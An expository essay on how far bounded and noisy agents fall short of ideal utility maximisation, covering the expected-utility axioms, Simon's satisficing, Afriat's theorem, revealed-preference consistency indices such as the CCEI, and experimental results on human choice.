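# How Close Bounded and Noisy Agents Come to Ideal Utility Maximisation

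## What is an ideal utility maximiser, and what would it mean to be close to one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program, anything that chooses) should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard model is an ideal agent whose preferences fit a single scale of numbers, called utilities, and who always takes the option with the highest utility. Hardly anyone thinks real agents manage this. People contradict themselves, run out of time, and answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers study how much that matters in two ways. Some, mostly in economics and psychology, measure how badly actual choices break the rules that an ideal agent obeys. Others, drawing heavily on computer science and game theory, start from an agent that only roughly maximises utility and work out how well it does. Both groups describe agents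 as "close" to the ideal, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

### The ideal agent

The theory starts from preferences and introduces numbers later. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone is choosing a holiday in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. Her preferences are complete if, for any two of the cities, she likes one better or likes them equally. They are transitive only if, when she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

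Both conditions have critics. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, since a sensible person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence, known as the money pump. Suppose the traveller will swap a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, then swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a dollar to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. After three trades, each of which she wanted, she has her original ticket and one dollar less, and nothing in her preferences stops her from repeating the trades.

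Preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. The function assigns each option a number, and one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. If an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can assign the cities 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 99 and 1, because so far only the order of the numbers matters. Maximising utility in this minimal sense means choosing in line with a consistent ranking, and the agent need not use any numbers to do it.

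The theory uses lotteries to measure how much better one city is than another. A lottery is a list of prizes with a known probability for each, say a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the traveller finds that lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. This is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. In general, a lottery that yields prize xᵢ with probability pᵢ has expected utility Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), and the ideal agent ranks lotteries by that sum.

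The usual reason for ranking lotteries by expected utility, rather than by their worst prize, say, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit some expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, means that if Bangkok ranks between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok. The fourth, independence, is the most important. It means that if lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, keeps that order. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

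People's choices sometimes violate independence, though the principle sounds hard to deny. The best-known case goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In one version, a player chooses between a sure $2,400 and a gamble on a draw from a hundred tickets, which pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on another 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In a second problem, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people switch to the $2,500. By independence, the 66 tickets should make no difference, because in each problem they pay the same whichever option the player picks. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money yields both choices.

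For choices over time, the ideal is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each period of delay. A reward X due in t periods is therefore worth X·γᵗ today, for some fixed γ below 1. The axiom behind this is stationarity, one of the postulates in Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Under stationarity, delaying two dated rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers $100 today to $120 in a week, for example, also prefers $100 in a year to $120 in a year and a week.

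An agent can be close to the ideal and still have bad goals, because the ideal requires only that its preferences be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a "minimal account of rationality", which leaves aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate. A man who wants above all to ruin his brother can satisfy all four axioms if he ranks every option and every lottery by how well it serves that end.

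### Settling for good enough

According to the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, an ideal utility maximiser must know the possible outcomes of each option, assign a definite value to every outcome, and be able to rank them all. To maximise expected utility, it must also assign each outcome a probability. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations, or could, in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player can examine far fewer by looking only for a line that ends in a clearly won position and giving up on a move once the opponent has a good reply. Fewer than 100 were enough in the two positions on which Simon tried this.

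Such a player looks for a good move without asking whether it is the best. In Simon's general account, an aspiration level, a threshold above which an outcome counts as satisfactory, replaces the full scale of utilities. Someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above it. A buyer offering $25,000 might have come the following week, but to compute the best price to hold out for, the seller would need the probabilities of all future offers, and sellers seldom have those. Simon's seller starts with a high threshold and raises or lowers it as offers come in. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of work on this idea, which Simon named satisficing.

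Its modern descendant is approximate maximisation, or ε-maximisation, which means choosing an option whose utility is at most ε below the best available. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, trace it to Simon's paper, but the two ideas differ. The house seller can check an offer against $15,000 while knowing nothing about the offers she has not seen, whereas ε measures the distance from the best option, which a limited agent may never find. An agent that accepts anything worth 9 or more gives up at most 1 if the best option is worth 10, but may give up 91 if the best is worth 100. So the two ideas match only for a fixed problem with a fixed threshold, and even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out, only if one ignores the search procedure, which was much of what interested Simon. ε-maximisation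 is still useful for some purposes, because a statement about ε can hold for any agent, however it chooses.

Simon's seller is a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory, attention or computing power. Her errors may be systematic, because she sells at the same price whenever she gets the same offers in the same order and starts with the same threshold. A noisy agent may choose differently when it faces the same problem again, like a wine taster who prefers the left glass before lunch and the right glass after it. Most real agents are presumably both bounded and noisy, but the difference matters when inferring preferences from behaviour. Observing many repetitions of a choice may reveal a noisy agent's consistent preference, but it doesn't help with a bounded agent that makes the same mistake each time.

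The axioms constrain preferences at a single moment, so changing one's mind does not violate them. The traveller who picks Bangkok in May and Cardiff in June may be noisy, or may have read something that made Cardiff more appealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that much of the experimental evidence for intransitive preferences conflates inconsistency at one time with change over time.

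### Three senses of "close"

An agent might be close to the ideal because it breaks an axiom only slightly. Suppose the traveller finds two lotteries equally good. Independence requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the same third lottery. If she is indifferent only when one lottery's share of its mixture rises from 50% to 52%, she violates the axiom, but the correction needed is just 0.02. Chambers and Echenique define a relaxed independence axiom along these lines, in which a correction smaller than ε must always be enough. Economists with shopping data use other measures, based on cycles among purchases.

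"Close" can also mean that the agent loses little utility, and an error rate alone is a poor guide to that. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9.8 and 4. An agent that always picks the one worth 9.8 is wrong every time but loses only 0.2 per choice. A noisy agent that picks the best option 70% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and the worst 10% of the time loses 0.64 per choice on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 6), more than three times as much, even though it is usually right.

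The agent's utility function might instead be close to an ideal one. The agent then maximises something that is not quite an expected utility. For example, a second traveller also assigns 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but she dislikes risk for its own sake and values the earlier lottery, with its 3/4 chance of Cardiff, at 0.70. The lottery's expected utility is 0.75, so her function and the ideal one differ by 0.05 on this lottery. The distance between the two functions is the largest such gap over all lotteries, often written as δ in the literature.

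Losses and distances of this kind are differences in utility, which mean nothing until someone fixes the utility scale. If we know only how the agent ranks the three options, the utilities 10, 9.8 and 4 represent its preferences no better than 10, 4.1 and 4, so the loss from taking the middle option could be nearly anything. Knowing its preferences over lotteries removes most of that freedom, but we can still multiply every utility by the same positive number or add the same constant to each without changing the preferences they represent. Multiplying by 1,000 turns the loss of 0.2 into 200. Adding 990 instead turns a loss of 2% (0.2 out of 10) into one of 0.02% (0.2 out of 1,000).

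The usual remedy is to put the worst option at 0 and the best at 1. The middle option then sits at 5.8/6, or about 0.967, so the loss from choosing it instead of the best is one thirtieth. This means that taking the middle option is exactly as bad as accepting a one in thirty chance of getting the worst option instead of the best. Chambers and Echenique use a scale of this sort for lotteries, and note that without one the distance between two utility functions could be made arbitrarily large or small.

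Even a fixed scale depends on the values at its ends. If we add a fourth option worth −1,000, which the agent never takes, the same loss shrinks from one thirtieth of the range to about one five-thousandth. An agent can therefore look nearly ideal because one of the available options was very bad. Fixing the scale also doesn't make agents comparable in how much they care. Two people who each lose a thirtieth of their range may be giving up very different things, since one person's scale might run from torment to bliss and the other's from dull to pleasant.

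An agent can be close to ideal in one of these three senses and far from it in another. An agent that always takes the option worth 4 may break no axiom, because a utility function that ranks that option highest would explain all its choices. By the original numbers, though, it gets 6 less than the best option every time. Whether that is a failure depends on where the numbers came from. If they are points in a test or dollars in an experiment, the agent may want something other than points or dollars.

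It can go the other way too. Let three options stand near the top of a scale that runs from 0 to 10, at 10, 9.99 and 9.98, and let an agent take the 10 over the 9.99, the 9.99 over the 9.98, and the 9.98 over the 10. Its preferences run in a circle, which is about as plain a breach of transitivity as there could be, and no choice between two of the options costs it more than 0.02. (A patient trader with a money pump could make it pay more than that in the end.)

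So we can't infer how much utility an agent loses from a measured violation alone, or conclude that its preferences are orderly because the loss is small. Under some conditions, though, closeness in one sense does guarantee closeness in another. Chambers and Echenique prove this for lotteries, where nearly obeying independence guarantees a nearby expected utility function. The general question is when such guarantees hold.

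## How is distance from utility maximisation measured in actual choices?

Economists cannot observe a shopper's utility function, but they can often observe what she bought, what she paid, and so what else she could have bought with the money. Revealed preference means inferring preferences from such records. If she bought one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we infer that she likes her own basket at least as much. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, we infer that she likes her own strictly more. If she liked the cheaper basket just as much, she could have bought it, spent the change on more of something she likes, and ended up better off.

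These inferences can contradict each other. Echenique's *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives a two-purchase example, which we can illustrate with apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $0.50 a kilo and pears $1, and a shopper buys 0.4 kilos of apples and 0.8 kilos of pears. By Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys one kilo of apples and no pears. She spends exactly $1 each day. On Monday the Friday basket would have cost only $0.50, so we infer that she prefers the Monday basket. On Friday the Monday basket would have cost $0.80, so we infer that she prefers the Friday basket.

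The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles like this one, of any length. Here pᵢ denotes the prices at purchase i, xᵢ the basket she bought, and pᵢ·xⱼ what basket j would have cost her then. In a cycle, she bought each basket when she could have afforded the next (pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ), and the last when she could have afforded the first. Her purchases violate GARP if they contain a cycle in which at least one basket she passed over was strictly cheaper than the one she bought instead.

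Here too, a change of taste can look like inconsistency. A shopper who stopped liking pears on Wednesday could violate GARP even if she maximised her utility on both days.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a single utility function satisfies GARP, provided that she can always be made a little better off. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that, conversely, any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP is rationalisable, meaning that some utility function explains all of the purchases exactly.

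The proof goes through a set of inequalities. For each purchase i, we look for a number φᵢ, which will be the utility of basket i, and a positive number λᵢ, which will be the value of an extra dollar at that purchase. They must satisfy

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for all i and j.

Basket j can therefore be better than basket i by at most its extra cost at the prices of purchase i, converted into utility at the rate λᵢ. If basket j was cheaper at those prices, it must be worse by at least the saving, converted at the same rate. For the apples and pears, the inequalities are φ_F ≤ φ_M − 0.5λ_M and φ_M ≤ φ_F − 0.2λ_F, where M and F stand for Monday and Friday. Each basket would have to be worse than the other, so no solution exists.

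When there is a solution, Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, show how to turn it into a utility function:

u(x) = the smallest of φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ), over all purchases i.

The inequalities imply that u(xⱼ) = φⱼ. Any basket x that she could have afforded at purchase j has pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) ≤ 0, so its utility is at most φⱼ. Her choice xⱼ therefore maximised u within her budget.

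The hard step is to show that GARP guarantees a solution. We can treat each purchase as a town and pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) as the toll on the road from i to j, where a negative toll pays the traveller. GARP rules out any round trip on which no toll is positive and at least one is negative, but it allows round trips whose total is negative because a large payment outweighs a small charge. Afriat's theorem implies that we can multiply the tolls on all the roads out of each town i by some positive λᵢ so that no round trip has a negative total. Cheapest routes then exist, and φⱼ can be the cost of the cheapest route from a fixed starting town to town j.

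The function built this way is continuous and concave, and it always rises when the shopper gets more of everything, so no finite set of purchases can refute those three assumptions on its own. The function is also far from unique. Fostel and colleagues point out that if each basket was too expensive to buy on every other occasion, then for any ranking of the baskets, some utility function with that ranking fits the data. Satisfying GARP is weak evidence of utility maximisation in such a case, because the shopper never had a chance to contradict herself.

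### Six ways to score a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who violates it by a cent fails, as does one who chooses at random. Economists have proposed several indices to measure how badly a shopper fails.

The most popular measure is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in 1973. It shrinks every budget to the same share e, so we infer that she prefers basket i to basket j only if j would have cost at most e times what she spent on i. A smaller e leaves fewer comparisons. The CCEI is the largest e at which no cycle remains, or strictly the upper limit of such values, since a cycle can survive at the limit itself. In the example, the Monday basket cost 80% of Friday's budget. Any e below 0.8 makes that basket unaffordable on Friday and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 0.8.

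Hal Varian's index, from 1990, allows a different share for each purchase and then combines the shares into one number. We can leave Monday's budget whole and cut Friday's to just under 0.8. If we average the shares, the score is 0.9.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest fraction of purchases that we can keep without a violation. Here, dropping either of the two purchases removes the violation, so the index is 1/2.

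The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the shopper's inconsistency. Suppose that the two days repeat every week and the goods don't spoil. The trader buys the Friday basket on Monday for $0.50 and the Monday basket on Friday for $0.80, then sells her each basket for $1 on the day she wants it. The trader earns $0.70, or 35% of the $2 she spends. When the data contain many cycles, researchers have to combine their costs. For example, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages over cycles of two purchases.

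The minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of discarding enough comparisons to break every cycle, as a share of total spending. All the purchases stay in the data. A comparison is the inference that she prefers basket i to basket j, and the cost of discarding it is the amount she would have saved at purchase i by taking j instead. This is $0.50 for Monday's comparison and $0.20 for Friday's. Discarding Friday's is enough, so the index is 0.20/2, or 10%.

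The swaps index measures how many better options the shopper overlooked. When goods come in any quantity, there are infinitely many baskets to count, so Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, use the size of the region that the overlooked baskets fill. On a graph with apples on one axis and pears on the other, each day's affordable baskets form a triangle of area 1. Suppose the Monday basket is the better one. Then on Friday she overlooked at least every affordable basket that matches or exceeds its 0.4 kilos of apples and 0.8 kilos of pears. The $0.20 left over after buying the Monday basket would pay for another 0.2 kilos of apples or 0.4 kilos of pears, so those baskets fill a triangle of area ½ × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the Friday basket were better, the corresponding triangle on Monday would have an area of 0.25. The index takes the smaller figure, 0.04.

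| Index | Score in the example | Perfect score | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 1 | Fast |
| Varian (average) | 0.9 | 1 | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks (share kept) | 0.5 | 1 | NP-hard |
| Money pump | 35% | 0 | Easy for cycles of two, but the number of longer cycles can explode |
| Minimum cost | 10% | 0 | NP-hard |
| Swaps | 0.04 | 0 | Requires a search over rankings of the baskets |

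The scores differ partly because the indices treat the two halves of the cycle differently. The shopper passed over a saving of $0.50 on Monday and one of $0.20 on Friday. The money pump index adds the two savings. The CCEI, Varian's index and the minimum cost index all break the cycle on Friday, where the saving is smaller, but the CCEI measures the cut to that one budget, while the other two spread it over both days.

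The Houtman-Maks index does not account for the amount of money involved in a violation. If pears had cost about $0.74 on Friday instead of $0.50, the Monday basket would have cost $0.99 that day. The CCEI would rise to 0.99 and the minimum cost index would fall to 0.5%, but we would still have to discard half the data. The money pump index would stay above 25%, because Monday's saving is unchanged.

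Some of these indices are much easier to compute than others. GARP takes little time to check. A standard algorithm finds every chain of comparisons among n purchases in a number of steps proportional to n³, then looks for a chain that a strict comparison closes into a cycle. To find the CCEI, one repeats this check at different budget shares. Only about n² shares can matter, since each is the cost of one basket divided by the spending on another. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives this ease of computation as the main reason the CCEI is so widely used.

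The Varian, Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm computes them quickly in every case. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved this for the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, and Shiozawa proved it for the minimum cost index in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*. Cherchye and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can quickly approximate the Houtman-Maks index within a fixed factor unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP). Researchers are still looking for more compact formulations of the problem, as in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026).

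The computational difficulty is manageable for datasets of ordinary size. Chen, Lanier and Quah used integer programming to compute the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices for 267 American households, with 39 to 52 purchases each. Which households looked more consistent depended on the index. Households ranked similarly on the CCEI and Varian's index (rank correlation 0.92), but the correlation between the CCEI and Houtman-Maks was only 0.44.

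### What a score of 0.8 means

A CCEI of 0.8 means that the shopper approximately maximises utility in a precise sense. For any share e below 0.8, a single utility function ranks each of her baskets at least as high as everything she could have bought with that share of her budget. This follows from Afriat's theorem, which still holds if we cut each budget to a share e, with the inequalities becoming φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − e xᵢ). In Polisson and Quah's formulation, her basket is at least as good as any that is more than 20% cheaper.

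We can write down such a function for the apples and pears. Take e = 0.75, and let m be what a basket costs at Monday's prices and f what it costs at Friday's. One solution of the inequalities yields the utility function

u = the smaller of m − 0.5 and 5f − 3.75.

The Monday basket has m = 1 and f = 0.8, so its utility is 0.25. No basket costing $0.75 or less on Monday has a utility above 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The Friday basket has m = 0.5 and f = 1, so its utility is 0. No basket costing $0.75 or less on Friday has a utility above 5 × 0.75 − 3.75 = 0. So she maximised this function on both days, if we ignore the last quarter of each budget. With the whole budget, she could have done better on Friday by buying the Monday basket.

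The CCEI resembles ε-maximisation, but it measures the shortfall in money. This avoids the problem of scale, because the measure doesn't depend on the utilities we assign to the baskets. But 20% of a budget may matter a great deal or hardly at all. If utility rises steeply over the last few dollars, a shopper with a high CCEI may still be giving up a lot of utility.

The CCEI also has a psychological interpretation. By the Weber-Fechner law, people notice that one light is brighter than another only when the ratio of their intensities exceeds some constant. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, applies this idea to baskets of goods. Suppose a shopper is sure to notice an improvement only when a basket grows by a factor of at least λ. Dziewulski proves that the smallest λ that can account for her choices is 1 divided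 by the CCEI, so a CCEI of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 1.25.

On Friday the shopper could have bought the Monday basket with 25% more of everything for exactly $1. If she notices increases of 25%, she would have seen that this larger basket was better than the Monday basket, but she did not find it noticeably better than the one she chose. She therefore truly prefers the Friday basket to the Monday basket. If she notices only larger increases, this argument fails, because an even larger version of the Monday basket was beyond her budget. Monday's choice still implies that she prefers the Monday basket, since she could have afforded twice the Friday basket that day. With only that inference left, there is no contradiction.

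Both readings fit exactly the same data, so we can't tell from a CCEI of 0.8 whether she failed to see the difference or didn't care enough to act on it. The analogy with the senses is also loose. As Dziewulski (2021) acknowledges in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, the Weber-Fechner law describes how often people notice a difference over many trials, while the model uses a sharp cut-off.

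The 2021 paper extends this idea to any kind of option. An agent may choose x if, for every available y,

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y),

where the threshold δ(y) can vary with y. If it is the same number for every option, this is ε-maximisation. With nothing else assumed, the model would explain any behaviour, because the agent might be indifferent to everything. The researcher therefore has to specify when one option is so clearly better than another that the agent would never pick the worse of the two. Whenever she picks x although something clearly better than y was available, we infer that she strictly prefers x to y. Dziewulski proves that, under mild conditions, some utility function and threshold explain the data exactly when these strict inferences form no cycle.

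Whether our shopper still contradicts herself depends on how much more a basket must contain to count as clearly better. If any basket with more of both fruits counts, she does, because on each day she could have bought the other day's basket and a bit more of each fruit. If a basket needs 30% more of each fruit, she doesn't. She could have afforded the enlarged Friday basket on Monday, when it would have cost $0.65, but not the enlarged Monday basket on Friday, when it would have cost $1.04.

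The model also lets us recover some of her true preferences, even though she does not always act on them. Suppose she picks x when z is available, and z is clearly better than y. Then u(x) ≥ u(z) − δ(z), because otherwise she would not have picked x, and u(z) − δ(z) > u(y), because otherwise she might sometimes pick y over z. So u(x) > u(y). With a 30% threshold, we can conclude that our shopper truly prefers the Monday basket and that her mistake was on Friday. With a threshold above 100%, we could conclude nothing, because neither comparison would hold.

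Another approach leaves the budgets unchanged and compares tastes with prices. On Friday a kilo of apples cost as much as two kilos of pears. If an ideal shopper bought some of each at those prices, she would be just willing to swap two kilos of pears for one of apples. Economists call this match between willingness to trade and relative prices a first-order condition. In *Relaxed Optimization*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) propose an index equal to the smallest mismatch that can explain the data. An index of ε means that, under some utility function, a shopper's willingness to trade always lies between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) times the relative price (or comes arbitrarily close to doing so). They use ratios so that the index does not change when a shop sells milk by the quart instead of the gallon.

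For the apples and pears, the index is 1/3. On Friday, a kilo of apples cost as much as two kilos of pears. Suppose the shopper acted as if it cost only as much as 4/3 kilos of pears, which is one third less. At those imagined prices, the Monday basket costs exactly as much as the Friday basket, and if apples seemed any cheaper, the Monday basket would be beyond her budget.

De Clippel and Rozen prove that 1 − CCEI is never larger than their index (here 0.2 against 0.33). A shopper whose trade-offs nearly match prices must therefore have a high CCEI, but a shopper with a high CCEI may still make trade-offs that are far from matching prices. In an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults, the two indices ranked about 15% of all pairs of participants differently by consistency.

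### Does a higher score mean a more rational shopper?

Echenique, who counted at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI, argues that many papers are wrong to describe a shopper with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of her income. Waste means that she could have achieved the same thing for less money. That can't mean the same utility, since by assumption no utility function fits her choices. If it means the same baskets, the saving isn't 20%. The shopper could have bought both baskets at Friday's prices for $1.80, which saves 10% of the $2 she spent. She could also have bought each basket on the day she bought the other, for a total of $1.30, which saves 35%, the same figure as the money pump index.

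In reply, Polisson and Quah say they see no "interpretive difficulties" with the index and state what it guarantees. Whichever utility function we attribute to the shopper, there is at least one purchase where she could have reached the same utility for about 20% less. Under some utility function, she could never have saved noticeably more than 20% on any purchase. The figure is therefore a bound on the loss at her worst purchase, under the utility function most favourable to her. In the example, the whole loss can fall on Friday, which makes it about 10% of her total spending.

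Polisson and Quah also explain why the money a family could have saved by buying the same baskets at other times is a poor measure of waste. Suppose a family buys one unit each of two foods when each costs $1, and two units of each during a festival, when each costs $2. It spends $10 in all, but would have spent $8 if it had bought the large basket at the ordinary prices and the small one at the festival prices. Yet these purchases satisfy GARP, and it isn't irrational to want to eat more at a festival.

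I think the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Echenique recommends that researchers use wording from an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's note, and he mostly objects to the many papers that don't use it.

The other objection, that the CCEI doesn't reflect how often choices conflict, is harder to answer. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have a Hyde self that spends 10% of the budget on the first good and 90% on the second, and a Jekyll self that does the reverse. Each shopper has $1 to spend in each of ten periods, and the prices alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Alice is Hyde in the first nine periods and Jekyll in the tenth, while Bob switches every period. Alice is plainly more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8. A single conflict between Hyde's choice at the first prices and Jekyll's at the second is enough to produce that score,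 and repeating the conflict doesn't lower it.

Alice and Bob do differ on other indices. Dropping Alice's last purchase makes the rest of her choices consistent, so her Houtman-Maks score is 0.9, while Bob's choices become consistent only after dropping half of his purchases. The average version of Varian's index is 0.96 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob.

Switching to another index doesn't always help, though. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods and two purchases, the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5 as the two selves grow further apart in how they divide their spending. Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem, because each self's basket also becomes more expensive at the other's prices, which makes the contradiction look milder.

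These indices can be interpreted as measuring how much money inconsistency costs at the prices a shopper happens to face, and a big change in taste may cost little at some prices. Echenique concedes that the distance between spending shares is an arbitrary measure of instability. But this interpretation makes the score harder to treat as a trait of the person, because the same change in taste would score differently at other prices. It also leaves no obvious line between a good score and a bad one. Varian once suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", by analogy with statistical significance. Echenique advises reporting several indices and saying where they disagree.

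### Can we recover the utility function?

Chen, Lanier and Quah show that, for most of the standard indices, there is usually no utility function that best fits a nearly consistent shopper's choices and could be treated as hers.

In borderline cases, choices can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose a shopper buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending $12 each time. The second basket would have cost $9 at the first prices, and the first basket would have cost exactly $12 at the second prices. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is 1 because the slightest cut to the budgets breaks the cycle. If she had spent the first $12 on slightly less of the first good and slightly more of the second, that basket would have cost more than $12 at the second prices, and there would be no violation.

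An index must therefore either give this shopper a perfect score even though her purchases are inconsistent, or jump when her purchases change very slightly. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can avoid both faults if we allow every continuous utility function by which more is better. The CCEI, Varian's index and the swaps index have the first fault, and the Houtman-Maks and money pump indices have the second. The first fault is fairly mild, because it occurs only when an arbitrarily small change in the purchases would make them consistent.

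The consequences for utility functions are more serious, because a best-fitting one may not exist. In the apples and pears example, a utility function exists for every budget share e below 0.8, but not for 0.8 itself. If we set λ_M = 1, the relaxed inequalities require λ_F, the value of an extra dollar on Friday, to be at least (e − 0.5)/(0.8 − e). This minimum is 5 when e = 0.75, 29 when e = 0.79 and 299 when e = 0.799. It grows without limit as e approaches 0.8, so for any utility function we pick, another fits slightly better.

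When purchase data violate GARP, no utility function fits best by Varian's index or the swaps index, and only in rare cases does one fit best by the CCEI. The Houtman-Maks index always has a best-fitting function, because any function that explains the largest consistent set of purchases fits best. Of the 267 households, 94% violated GARP and so had no best-fitting function by most of the standard measures.

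We can still infer some of a shopper's preferences. Chen, Lanier and Quah say that she robustly prefers one basket to another if every utility function that fits well enough ranks them that way. Under the CCEI, our shopper robustly prefers the Monday basket, which matches what we inferred from the 30% threshold. Under Houtman-Maks, she robustly prefers neither basket, because we can drop either purchase.

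For each household, Varian's index was used to bound how much more of other soft drinks and juices would make up for a 25% cut in soda. The median lower bound was 10% more of the other drinks and the median upper bound was 63%, so the data constrain estimates of what these households want, but only loosely. The CCEI and Houtman-Maks gave broadly similar results.

Stronger assumptions about the utility function can ensure that a best fit exists. For example, if we require a risk-averse expected utility function, any limit of explainable purchase records is itself explainable. We can then measure the distance to the nearest explainable record and find a utility function that explains it.

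## How close do people come?

Most researchers who study this question use a computer task instead of shopping data. In each round, a participant divides a budget of points between two accounts by clicking on a straight line on a graph. A point usually costs more in one account than in the other. At the end, the computer picks one round at random and pays out one of its two accounts, each with probability 1/2. The accounts take the place of apples and pears, so the same indices apply. Because the experimenters set the prices, they can make the budget lines cross often, which gives each participant many chances to contradict herself.

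Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, set the pattern for large studies of this kind. They gave 25 budgets each to 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, the same people whose trade-offs de Clippel and Rozen later compared with prices. The average CCEI was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to choose inconsistently.

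Someone can get a high CCEI in this task while making plain mistakes. A person who always puts everything into the first account gets a perfect score, because she maximises the number of points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, and the first is often more expensive. Suppose that points cost 2 in the first account and 1 in the second, and that someone spends a budget of 100 on 40 points in the first and 20 in the second. She has an even chance of getting 40 or 20. She could have had the same chances for 80, by buying 20 points in the first account and 40 in the second, and spent the rest on more points. Her choice violates first-order stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff and a better chance of reaching some, so no attitude to risk justifies taking the dominated option.

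To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. A participant who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities should be just as willing to make the mirror-image choice. In the example, the chosen basket and its mirror image would each have cost 80 at the other's prices, so the two choices are inconsistent and the CCEI is 0.8. Adding the mirror images lowered the average CCEI in the Dutch sample from 0.881 to 0.733.

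### From any utility function to expected utility

Respecting dominance is still a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) measured how much people lose at each step from the first to the second. Their data come from an experiment in which 154 people at two Californian universities each divided 50 budgets among three accounts, A, B and C. Participants knew that B had a 1/3 chance of being the account that paid, but not how the other 2/3 was split between A and C.

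Dembo and colleagues computed four scores for each person. Every score is the largest share of the budgets at which her choices fit a given standard:

- The first standard is the ordinary CCEI, which allows any utility function by which more is better.
- The second also requires her to treat A and C alike and to respect dominance as far as the known probabilities settle it. For example, she must prefer 60 in both A and C and 30 in B to the reverse, because that gives her a 2/3 chance of 60 instead of a 1/3 chance.
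- The third requires her to respect dominance on the assumption that all three accounts are equally likely to pay, so that moving the same three amounts between accounts makes no difference to her.
- The fourth is expected utility with those equal probabilities, ⅓u(A) + ⅓u(B) + ⅓u(C).

Each standard includes the ones before it, so a person's score can only fall from one to the next.

| Standard | Exactly consistent (of 154) | Score above 0.9 |
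|---|---|---|
| Any utility function | 20 | Between 75% and 90% |
| Dominance, using only the known probabilities | 1 | 68% |
| Dominance, with equal probabilities | 0 | 45% |
| Expected utility | 0 | 29% |

Only 13% of the participants were exactly consistent with any utility function, and nobody was exactly consistent with expected utility. Most came close to maximising some utility function, with a median CCEI of 0.964. Everyone who violated GARP had at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other, and for all but four people, cycles of three or more choices made no difference to the CCEI.

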